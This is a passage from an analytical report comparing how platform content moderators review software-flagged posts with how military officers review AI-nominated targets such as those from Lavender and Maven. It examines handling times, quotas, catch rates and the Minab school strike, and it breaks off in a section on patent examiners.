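# What Content Moderation Queues Predict About Human Review of Machine-Nominated Targets

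## How flagged posts and nominated targets reach a human reviewer

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts may stay on an online platform. On the largest platforms, software first flags posts that probably break a rule, and a person then reviews them and agrees or disagrees. Platforms have worked this way for years, and a good deal is known about how long reviewers take over a post, what they miss, how often they agree with each other, and how the work affects them.

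Some armed forces now use a similar arrangement to choose what to attack. Software searches intelligence data and nominates people or places as military targets, and a human approves or rejects each nomination. The best-known examples are Lavender in Israel and Maven in the United States. Such software is usually called a decision-support system because it proposes or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. Much less is public about the people who make those decisions. The question is therefore what the known behavior of people who review flags all day on platforms suggests about people who review target nominations.

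The answer depends in part on where the reviewer sits in each process, and on who else looks at the item before and after.

### From a post to an appeal

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) gives a useful outline of moderation. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote it after two years of work with six companies, including Facebook and YouTube. The outline is simplified and may not match any one service exactly.

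Suppose a user uploads a clip of a street fight, with a caption that could be a threat or a joke. Automated systems first compare the clip with databases of material known to break the rules, and block it if they find a match. This clip is new, so it passes, and other users can see it within seconds.

A classifier then scores the clip. A classifier is a program that has learned from posts people sorted earlier, and its score expresses how confident it is that the new post breaks a rule. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, the scoring and the response to the score are separate. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model makes the prediction, and another system determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human. What happens next depends on the threshold, the machine score above which an item is flagged. To take invented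 numbers, a platform might delete automatically above 0.95 and flag for human review above 0.6. If the clip scores 0.7, it goes to a person. If it scores 0.5, nothing happens unless a user reports it, usually by picking the broken rule from a list. (Ofcom mostly keeps the word "flag" for software and "report" for people, a distinction worth holding on to, though both can lead to the same reviewers.)

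Whoever sets the threshold also sets the workload. Lowering it sends more posts to review, and if the number of reviewers stays the same, serious cases may wait longer or go unreviewed, as TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* points out. (TSPA is the Trust & Safety Professional Association, a body for people who do this work.)

The clip sits in a review queue, the list of flagged items waiting for a human decision. Few large platforms work through that list in order of arrival, because a harmful post that is spreading fast would then wait behind thousands of trivial ones. Meta ranks posts by how severe the harm could be, how quickly people are sharing them, and how likely they are to break a rule. Before it adopted this ranking, its reviewers spent most of their time on user reports, many of them about harmless posts. The clip often stays visible while it waits. TSPA notes that most of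 the time between a report and a decision is normally spent in the queue, and only a small part is handling time, the time one reviewer spends on an item from opening it to deciding.

About 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram in 2020, the great majority of them employed by outside contractors, according to *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020). Users and software together reported more than three million items a day on Facebook alone. That is 200 items per moderator per day, a rough figure because some moderators worked on Instagram and none worked every day. By 2026 language models had replaced half of Meta's human review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised by heise online in *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The earlier years, when human queues were large, are the useful ones for a comparison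 with target review.

A reviewer who opens the clip has three main options: remove it, leave it up, or pass it to somebody more senior. Removal may also bring a penalty for the user, such as a temporary ban on posting. Reviewers often work from internal guidelines that are longer and more detailed than the published rules. Meta says in *How review teams work* that it sends posts that depend on context, such as possible bullying, to reviewers with the right language or subject knowledge, who can escalate them again to its policy staff. It also sometimes supplies background, for instance on a word that can be a slur or a term of pride depending on the speaker.

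Reviewers see only what software has flagged or somebody has reported. If the classifier gives a real threat a low score and nobody reports it, no reviewer will assess it.

Many platforms then recheck a sample of the decisions. Ofcom's outline omits this stage, but TSPA describes it as routine work done by the same review teams, subject experts or dedicated quality staff. It usually produces an accuracy score, the share of a reviewer's sampled decisions that the auditor agrees with.

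The user who posted the clip can normally appeal its removal. A moderator then reviews it again and either upholds the removal or restores the post. Platforms track the overturn rate, which in this report means the share of appealed decisions that they reverse. Some companies divide by all decisions instead, which gives a far smaller number under the same name. Under either definition, a low overturn rate may mean that reviewers are mostly right or that users have given up appealing.

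Meta also uses reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers, so a reviewer who confirms a mistaken flag may add a bad example to the training data for the next version.

### From intelligence to a strike

Military targeting involves more stages and more people than content moderation. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how NATO forces do it, drawing on NATO doctrine, targeting courses and exercises, and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The process has six phases, which overlap and repeat in practice. It covers attacks that staff plan in advance, but soldiers or ship crews defending themselves against an incoming attack have no time for it.

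In the first phase, guidance, NATO's member governments state the campaign's purpose and approve broad sets of permitted targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The joint force commander turns this guidance into concrete military tasks. A good deal of target selection therefore happens before anyone considers a particular building.

Analysts begin to consider particular buildings in the second phase, target development. They study how an enemy system works as a whole and which parts of it matter, which can take many months. Suppose that at this point software proposes a warehouse as an ammunition store. Software could plausibly be used at this stage, since Ekelhof observed in 2018 that autonomous technologies were appearing first in the intelligence branches, whose staff arguably do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting.

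The warehouse then goes through vetting, in which somebody checks that the intelligence is correct and up to date and that the building serves the enemy as the file describes. Vetting is the nearest equivalent to a moderator's review of a flagged post, and Ekelhof warns that leaving it out could lead to mistaken attacks and breaches of the laws of war. Staff then validate the target by asking whether destroying the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement allow it, and whether the site is politically or culturally sensitive. They also consider the likely civilian harm, what would happen if the force left the warehouse alone, and whether the attack would interfere with another operation.

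The air, land, maritime or special operations command now puts the warehouse forward for a joint list of targets, which is the step NATO calls nomination. The shared term is misleading, because NATO staff nominate a target after they have vetted and validated it, while a machine's nomination comes before anybody has checked anything.

Once the warehouse is on the joint list, a working group must review it before it can be attacked. A board then meets, typically with the commander, legal and political advisers, and representatives of the participating nations. The commander can approve the target, reject it, or suspend it, for example because the intelligence is insufficient. These options resemble the moderator's three fairly closely.

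In the third phase, specialists match a weapon to the target and estimate collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians and their property. The commander uses the estimate to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, which is the legal test of proportionality. The fourth phase is final approval and assignment to a unit. In the fifth, the unit goes through similar steps in finer detail, including the precautions the law requires, and carries out the strike. The sixth phase assesses whether the attack had the intended effect and was lawful, and the findings inform the guidance for later attacks. Ekelhof cautions that civilian harm may not be apparent after an air attack, and that finding it may require somebody on the ground.

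On paper, the warehouse gets several separate human checks and the clip gets one. How much protection the extra checks give depends on whether anyone at the later stages re-examines the intelligence. If the warehouse is really a bakery, a lawyer can correctly confirm that ammunition stores are lawful targets without catching the mistake. The people inside also have nothing equivalent to a user's appeal.

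The full process is also slow. Ekelhof describes how a force that has not prepared targets in peacetime could run out of them within days or weeks of the start of a war and be left reacting to events. This makes software that produces nominations quickly attractive. Doctrine cannot settle whether staff will still carry out every stage at the pace the software makes possible.

### The four outcomes of a review

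In any setting, a flag is correct or wrong, and the reviewer approves or rejects it. A flag is wrong if the item does not meet the criterion, as when a harmless joke is flagged as a threat or a bakery is nominated as an ammunition store. Approving a flag means accepting the machine's classification. On a platform, this leads to the post's removal, whereas "approving a post" would ordinarily mean leaving it up.

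The following numbers are invented. A reviewer works through 1,000 flags, of which 900 are correct.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong flags | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All flags | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong flags that the reviewer rejects, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct flags that the reviewer rejects, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The approval rate is the share of all flags that the reviewer confirms, here 91.5%.

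If these are posts, the platform takes down 60 harmless ones and leaves up 45 that break the rules. If they are nominations, and no later check intervenes, the force attacks 60 people or places by mistake and misses 45 real targets.

The approval rate is the easiest of the three to observe, since it takes only a count of decisions. Unfortunately it reveals little about the catch rate. Imagine a second reviewer who approves all 900 correct flags and rejects 85 of the 100 wrong ones. This reviewer also approves 915 flags, and so has exactly the same approval rate, with a catch rate more than twice as high. In general, if *p* is the share of flags that are correct, *f* the false rejection rate and *c* the catch rate, then

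approval rate = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

and somebody who knows only the left-hand side cannot work out *c*. TSPA notes that platforms often welcome a high rate of action on reviewed posts, as a sign that reviewers are spending their time on posts that need it. Reviewers who agreed with every flag would produce a high rate too. To learn the catch rate, somebody has to find out independently which flags were wrong. A platform can do that by looking at the post again. An army may have to get to the site of the strike.

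Automation bias is following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, which lowers the catch rate. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting the advice more than is warranted, which raises the false rejection rate. A reviewer who approves 98 of 100 flags may be entirely sensible if 98 of them are correct, but is showing severe automation bias if only 60 are.

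## What is known about the review of machine-nominated targets in Gaza and Iran

No armed force has published the catch rate or even the approval rate for real nominations. The public evidence consists of interviews with anonymous officers, official statements about procedure, a few talks by commanders, and leaks from an American investigation. Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest, so the source of each claim matters. More is known about Gaza than about Iran.

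### Lavender and the 20 seconds

Most of the debate goes back to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that the Israeli-Palestinian news site published with its partner Local Call. Its main sources are six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023 and worked with AI-generated targets. A senior officer whom the site calls B. supplied many of the best-known details.

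In earlier wars, the officers said, the army marked only senior commanders for killing at home, and staff spent a long time on each case, cross-checking the evidence of the man's rank, finding his address and establishing when he was there. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army began marking every member of Hamas's military wing for killing at home. The number of possible targets rose from a few dozen to tens of thousands, far too many for intelligence staff to build each case by hand.

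The army turned to Lavender to fill the gap. According to the officers, the software rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely that person is to be a militant. It learns which characteristics known militants share and searches for them in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics that a machine of this kind could use, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks that Lavender probably learns from a set of labelled militants and a large number of unlabelled people. Nobody has confirmed that the unlabelled people are civilians, so the ratings involve a good deal of guesswork.

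Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. B. described this as a peak, because the total varied with the threshold. At times the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then also marked police officers and civil defence workers. Nobody has said how many of the 37,000 an officer reviewed, or how many the army attacked.

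About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They concluded that it was right about the person's link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases, and the army then allowed officers to adopt its lists wholesale. The often-repeated error rate of about 10 percent comes from this sample. +972 does not give the exact sample size or explain how the checkers established who was a militant. It also describes the criterion in two ways, as affiliation with Hamas and as membership of its military wing, and a policeman employed by Hamas might meet only the first.

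Once the army had approved the lists, B. said, he needed to check only that the target was a man. The army believed that the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. An officer could usually tell the target's sex by listening to their voice. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day, and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If the target was a man, B. had permission to bomb him, subject to a check of the expected harm to others.

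What the officer checked matters more than how long he took. According to B., one common mistake arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Lavender also marked people who happened to have the same name and nickname as a militant, and people whose pattern of calls and messages resembled a militant's. Any such person who was male passed the officer's check. If B. has described the procedure correctly, it caught none of the men Lavender had marked by mistake, and listening to the voice for longer would not have helped.

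How widely this account applies is less clear. The 20-second figure comes from one officer, B., describing his own work. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up published later the same month, attributes it to "intelligence officers", which makes one man's estimate look like a general finding. B. was also talking about junior suspects. Another officer said that verifying the information was worth the time for a senior commander, but that for a junior militant the army would accept the software's margin of error.

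The officers also disagree about dates. By one account, approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, and the list of people to track grew after that. The officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs. The two accounts cannot both be quite right, and the difference affects estimates of how many people went through the 20-second check.

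The second human check was an assessment of civilian harm. One officer said that in the first weeks the army set a fixed limit of 20 civilian deaths for any junior suspect, and another put the limit at 15. Neither described weighing cases individually. Like the lawyer's check on the bakery, this check would probably have missed a mistaken identity, since it covered only the other people in the house.

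B. partly defended the system, saying he had much more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is a fair challenge to the assumption that more human judgment would have meant fewer wrongful deaths, but it does not explain why the army dropped the checks that might have caught the software's known mistakes.

### The Gospel and the pressure to produce targets

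Lavender nominates people, while an older system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), nominates buildings and other structures. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, made the Gospel widely known. It drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence.

The figures for the Gospel's output come from officials. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet that the army used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system generated 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. The military's spokesperson said Israel had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014, it attacked between 100 and 125 a day. The spokesperson's office also said the Gospel allowed the military to produce targets at a fast pace.

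The only evidence about the human review is testimony. A former intelligence officer said that a person would check the targets before each attack but did not need to spend much time on them. Another source had worked in the Targets Administrative Division, which the army set up in 2019 to speed up target production with AI. The source compared the division to a factory, with a checklist and no time to go into depth, and said "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

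That sentence is the closest thing in the public record to a moderator's throughput target, but it is only one person's impression of how superiors judged the division, and it gives no number. It also concerns targets produced, whereas a moderator's target counts items decided, so a moderator can meet it equally well by agreeing with the software or by rejecting the flag. If an army counts only finished targets, a rejected nomination adds nothing to the total. That would be a worse incentive than a moderator's, but nobody has established that the people reviewing nominations were judged this way.

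The Lavender officers described similar pressure. B. recalled superiors shouting "Bring us more targets", and said that on days when targets ran out the army attacked at a lower threshold. Another officer said he had once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. These accounts suggest that the pressure was real, but no source mentions a personal quota or a penalty for an officer who rejected too many nominations.

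### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the central claims. Its fullest response is a statement about Lavender that it sent to the Guardian.

The IDF denies using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It says its information systems merely help analysts gather and examine intelligence. IDF directives require analysts to examine potential targets independently and verify that they meet the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions. The IDF describes what journalists call Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and says that appearing in it does not make a person eligible for attack. IDF procedures also require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target. The IDF says that it does not strike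 when the harm would be excessive, and that it has never had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

If all this is accurate, the comparison with a moderator clicking through flags largely fails. Many of the 37,000 would be people listed in an intelligence file whom nobody had yet proposed to attack, and an analyst would have looked at the underlying material before any strike. The IDF can also see its whole process, whereas each of the six officers saw part of it during a chaotic few weeks.

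The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is hard to accept as it stands. In February 2023 the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200 presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said was first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or another tool with the same underlying technology. +972 Magazine, which obtained footage of the lecture, quotes the officer as saying his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions, which is also the IDF's position.

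Most of the rest of the IDF's reply describes what the directives require, whereas B. and his colleagues were describing what officers did. Both accounts could be true if the IDF generally required analysts to examine each target but accepted a much less thorough check for junior suspects. The IDF could largely settle this by publishing how long analysts spent examining targets and how many nominations they rejected, but its statement contains neither figure. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris that tries to reconcile the two accounts, points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. According to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

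### The Washington Post's account and a dissenting footnote

In December 2024 the Washington Post published an investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, based on documents it obtained and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Many of its sources were anonymous, and some may be the same people who had spoken to +972, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it would be if their sources were known to be independent.

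The Post gave the clearest account of review before the war. Analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources and keep the information fresh. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it entered the target bank. Predictions from Lavender needed two pieces of intelligence from human work, but two people told the Post that the army reduced this to one at the outset of the war. One soldier said that in the Gaza division, people poorly trained in the technology sometimes attacked human targets without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration the army required was that the target was male. This person thought it was acceptable to halve the work in a war, but said, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

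The Post also reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the operation around the clock, and that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Even three minutes is nine times B.'s 20 seconds. The article gives no source for the range, which covers buildings as well as people, so it cannot be compared directly with B.'s figure for junior suspects. Still, the range makes it unlikely that 20 seconds was the usual handling time across the whole operation.

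An individual analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, which supports the IDF's claim that independent examination was possible. But later in the review, the senior commanders who read the daily reports could not see whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former senior official doubted that even the person preparing the report knew. The commanders therefore could not single out the machine's nominations for closer scrutiny.

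The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. B. also signed off on recommendations, so the requirement is consistent with his account.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that the initial reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They argue that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had accepted, that is, Israel's rules of engagement. They discuss Lavender only in a footnote, citing the Post's investigation. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?*, mainly reports an experiment on automation bias among West Point cadets.

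The Post's investigation supports them only in part. It is evidence against the idea that operators generally had only seconds to review a target, but two of its sources described a check for sex alone, or no check, which is very close to what B. had said eight months earlier. Most likely, some officers approved junior suspects within seconds for some weeks, while other nominations took minutes or hours. Nobody outside the IDF knows what share were approved within seconds.

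The point about rules of engagement is more useful, and the officers who spoke to +972 would probably agree with it. B. said that checking only that the target was a man became the protocol. Others said that the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. An officer who approves a nomination in 20 seconds because his superiors have decided that 90 percent accuracy is good enough may be following instructions despite distrusting the software, rather than showing automation bias. Training him to be more sceptical would then achieve little unless the instructions also changed.

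### Maven and the war with Iran

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines image recognition, other machine learning and data from many sources to help staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues recount that, before 2026, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than two thousand. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

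Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). This number doesn't show how many of the targets Maven found. The United States had presumably prepared lists of Iranian targets long before the war, and Maven may have found some of the thousand and only sorted, updated or passed along the others. We also can't calculate the review time per target from this number, because nobody has reported how many people were reviewing at once.

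On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Other reports put the number of children at about 120.

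President Trump publicly blamed Iran at first, but later explanations have focused on American failures. Erfan, who writes a partisan newsletter, relays a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials reportedly named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's headline mentions only the overreliance on AI. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) summarises the same investigation for a Ukrainian outlet and lists outdated data, satellite images and Maven together.

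Other reporting suggests that people had a chance to prevent the strike. ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a Wall Street Journal article, says that an analyst's warning about inaccurate data went unheeded. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the matter, though the underlying report is American.

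Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Palantir's claim is compatible with most of the other explanations, because software can work correctly even when the record it displays is out of date or staff rely on it too much.

The more important uncertainty is where the warnings appeared. If the reviewer who approved the strike saw a notice that the file was old and went ahead anyway, either the reviewer failed or someone more senior had decided that such notices did not matter that day. If the warning was in a separate database that Maven did not display, the reviewer never had a fair chance to catch the mistake, and much of the fault lies with whoever designed the process. Public reporting does not establish which of these happened, or whether Maven nominated the school or only carried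 forward a target that people had chosen years earlier.

The Pentagon could answer these questions but has not. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Reuters's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, Newsweek reported.

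The number of known mistakes is only a minimum, so one school in a thousand targets implies an error rate of at least 0.1 percent. The strike on the school in Minab became known because so many children died there. A mistaken strike on an empty building, or on a single family, might never reach a newspaper.

### The missing figures

No public log shows how long reviewers spent on each target or what share of nominations they rejected, in Gaza or in Iran. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the Israeli military had used its tools, or to what extent it had combined them with other intelligence. The table lists the public evidence on each measure.

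| Measure | Gaza | Kind of evidence for Gaza | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling time | 20 seconds for junior suspects, for a period early in the war | One anonymous officer | No figure |
| | Three minutes to five hours for Gospel and Lavender recommendations | Later reporting, without attribution | |
| Throughput target | Pressure for more targets, but no number | Up to three anonymous sources | No figure |
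| Share of nominations that were wrong | About 10% in one sample | Anonymous officers | No figure |
| Approval rate | No figure | None | No figure |
| Catch rate | Zero for wrongly marked men, wherever the male check was the only one | Inference from anonymous testimony | No figure |
| False rejection rate | No figure | None | No figure |

The militaries may well have some of the missing numbers. Software that passes nominations to people can easily record when a reviewer opened each file and what they decided, and platforms calculate handling time from such records. Those records alone would not give the catch rate.

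## Seconds per decision and throughput targets

Platforms know how fast their moderators work, but most public figures come from workers and journalists rather than company logs. Those figures mix up three measurements that can differ by a factor of two or more for the same moderator.

Handling time excludes the wait in the queue, while response time runs from a user's report to the decision. A post that waits six hours in the queue and takes 30 seconds to judge therefore has a response time of just over six hours. Shift time per item is the length of a shift divided by the number of items decided. It includes meals, breaks and meetings, so it is normally longer than the average handling time. When a source gives only daily output, shift time per item is the only one of these measures that can be calculated. The term "review time" can also mislead because, according to TSPA, some platforms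 use it for the total time that several people spend on an item, including escalations and quality checks.

### Reported speeds

Christopher Gray began moderating Facebook posts in Dublin in 2017 for the contractor CPL. He told Barrett that the prescribed "average handling time" was 30 to 60 seconds, which meant 600 to 800 items in an eight-hour shift with breaks. When the queue backed up, he got through 1,000. His actual average must have been under 60 seconds, since 600 items at that pace would take ten hours. By the time Barrett's report appeared, Gray was suing CPL and Facebook over psychological harm, so he had a stake in how the job was portrayed.

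For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of another Facebook contractor, Cognizant, in Phoenix, Arizona. A moderator he calls Miguel spent less than 30 seconds on each item and decided up to 400 a day. In PBS NewsHour's *Facebook moderators battle hate speech and violence*, broadcast in May 2019, Newton said the goal was about 15 seconds for an image and 30 for a video. Even at 30 seconds each, 400 items take only three hours and 20 minutes. If Miguel worked an eight-hour day, he had 72 seconds of shift time for each of those 400 items, more than twice his handling time.

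More recent figures come from India. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), which summarises a study by one of its doctoral students, reports that moderators there routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift. That is about 19 seconds per item, or somewhat less after subtracting breaks.

Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed eleven TikTok workers in London for *Unveiling*, a report supported by a trade union. Their first target was 1,000 videos a day, which TikTok later changed to 172 an hour, or 21 seconds per video. The rules required them to watch each video to the end, and they mostly did so at double speed. At that speed, a 42-second video takes up the full 21 seconds and leaves no time to decide, so the extra time for longer videos has to come from shorter ones.

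| Place and date | Handling time | Output | Time per item, from output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin, from 2017 (Barrett) | 30 to 60 seconds, prescribed | 600 to 800 a shift; 1,000 when the queue backed up | 36 to 48 seconds; 29 seconds |
| Phoenix, 2019 (Newton) | Under 30 seconds | Up to 400 a day | 72 seconds |
| India, published 2025 (University of Queensland) | 15 to 20 seconds, apparently worked out from output | About 1,500 a shift | 19 seconds |
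| London, published 2026 (Gebrekidan) | No figure | 1,000 a day, later 172 an hour | 29 seconds, later 21 seconds |

The last column assumes an eight-hour day wherever the source gives daily output. People at several companies, in several countries, described making decisions in well under a minute. The table does not show that moderation has sped up over the years, because it covers four small groups of workers, some with grievances, and the items they reviewed ranged from profile text to video.

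### Targets that nobody calls quotas

Facebook has repeatedly denied setting quotas. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) calls it a "common misconception" that quotas drive reviewers to make hasty decisions, and says that reviewers do not have to evaluate any set number of posts. That December, Facebook (2018) described its reviewers as "focused on accuracy, not quotas". It later told Barrett that its contractors encouraged reviewers to take as much time as they needed.

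Newton's reporting partly supports the denial. Miguel had no quota, but managers monitored his output and asked him to explain himself when it fell into the 200s. A moderator who knows this will try to stay above 300 and will hesitate to ask an expert about a difficult post, because the wait would slow them down. In Dublin, according to Gray, the contractor's team leaders set daily "game plans" for how many items each person should process. Facebook could truthfully say that it required no set number while its contractors expected one. These accounts are much harder to reconcile with the claim that reviewers could take as long as they needed.

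TikTok's London workers said their target depended on their colleagues' performance. One of them, whom Gebrekidan calls Julius, described the system as "quota-based" and said that somebody who did 0.2 percent better might get the bonus instead. Such competition can put more pressure on workers than a fixed quota, because no number of videos guarantees the bonus.

The lack of a written quota for target review in the public record is therefore little evidence of how much pressure officers face. It would be more useful to know what happens to an officer whose count falls. The Israeli source who said that superiors judged his division by the number of targets it generated was in a position close to Miguel's, but he did not say what happened when the number was low.

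### How moderators save time

The Indian study, *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025), gives the best account of what moderators do under these targets. The researchers interviewed 16 moderators in depth and watched some of them work over a shared screen. They concluded that moderators settle on a decision that looks plausible rather than one consistent with other decisions, and that saving effort is part of how they reach it.

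*Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) describes a moderator who kept up her pace by skipping any item that needed de-ranking, which means making a post less visible without removing it. De-ranking took four steps in her software, while removing a post or ending a live stream took two. Impersonations and similar content often stayed online until another moderator dealt with them. On some platforms, according to the University of Queensland's summary, moderators instead removed a post altogether because de-ranking took longer.

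A second moderator worked with software that highlighted suspect words in yellow. Her supervisor had told her to leave no highlighted words on the profile, and the researchers watched her delete them without considering the context. She was no longer judging whether the text broke a rule. This looks like automation bias, but she was also following instructions. Other moderators had reduced the long guidelines to a list of dos and don'ts that they could remember and apply quickly.

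Reviewers can also save time by looking at only part of an item, often as a matter of official policy. According to TSPA, review time depends partly on clear guidance about how much of a long video to review, how far back to go in a user's history and whether to check external links. TSPA also recommends highlighting keywords and timestamps. This is sensible if the important evidence is usually highlighted, but reviewers who rely on the highlights will miss whatever the software failed to highlight.

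Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these habits are. The moderators were also poorly paid, briefly trained and easy to replace, and the study cannot separate the effect of short handling times from the effect of those conditions. It is useful because it shows how the moderators saved time. They chose different items, used a cruder test, or picked whichever action took fewer clicks, rather than just making the same judgment faster.

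### The capacity condition

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on how institutions can keep up with AI-generated material, states the underlying problem as an inequality. Thorough review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each item needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis. The multiplication is hardly controversial, but in most settings nobody has measured L, or how quickly review deteriorates once the work exceeds the time.

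Take the 37,000 people whom Lavender had reportedly marked at its peak. At the 20 seconds that one officer described, reviewing all of them would take about 206 reviewer-hours. At one hour each it would take 37,000. Twenty people reviewing for ten hours a day would finish the first job in about a day and the second in about six months. (The hour is only an illustration.)

If V × L is larger than C, some items go unreviewed or each gets a shallower review, and either way more wrong nominations get through. Suppose 10 percent of 37,000 nominations, or 3,700, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 40 percent of them stop 1,480 and let 2,220 through. If haste cuts the catch rate to 10 percent, they stop 370 and let 3,330 through. Naito points out that an institution observes only the errors it detects. A commander who counted rejected mistakes would see them fall from 1,480 to 370 and could easily conclude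 that the software had improved.

Naito also argues that in some fields the load will eventually outgrow any realistic increase in staff. If it grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers once offsets only 2.6 years of growth. This part of the argument does not apply to target review, because it assumes that any number of outsiders can submit as much as they like, as patent applicants can. An army sets the threshold of its own software, as the Lavender officers described, and can decide how many nominations it wants. If the queue is too long for its analysts, the army can raise the threshold, hire more analysts or accept shallower checks.

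### Why 1,000 strikes in a day gives no time per target

The 1,000 targets struck in a day in the war with Iran can't tell us how long each review took unless we also know how many people reviewed them and when. If one person had made every decision within that day, each would have taken at most 86 seconds on average. If a hundred people had shared the work, reviewing for eight hours each, they would have had 48 minutes per target. Staff could also have spent many hours vetting most of the targets months earlier, in which case the work on the day might have been a short check that nothing had changed.

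The published staffing figures don't show how long people spend judging each target either. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) repeats the comparison between 20 people with Maven and 2,000 without it. If the output was the same, staff time per target fell by 99 percent. But most of that saving could have come from less time searching for files and moving data between systems, and the 20 people might have spent as long judging each target as the 2,000 did.

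The same paper opens with a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper that advanced AI can finish in seconds some work that once took hours or days. He also said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but he did not say in the statement how long that decision takes.

### Evidence from patent examiners

The moderation studies describe people working quickly but don't compare them with the same people working slowly. The best evidence on that comparison comes from patent review. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Review of Economics and Statistics, 2017), Frakes and Wasserman used the fact that the United States Patent Office gives examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them.

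A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious, among other things, and spends an average of 19 hours on each application. The time allowed depends on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14. Each promotion between those grades cuts the time by roughly 10 to 15 percent.

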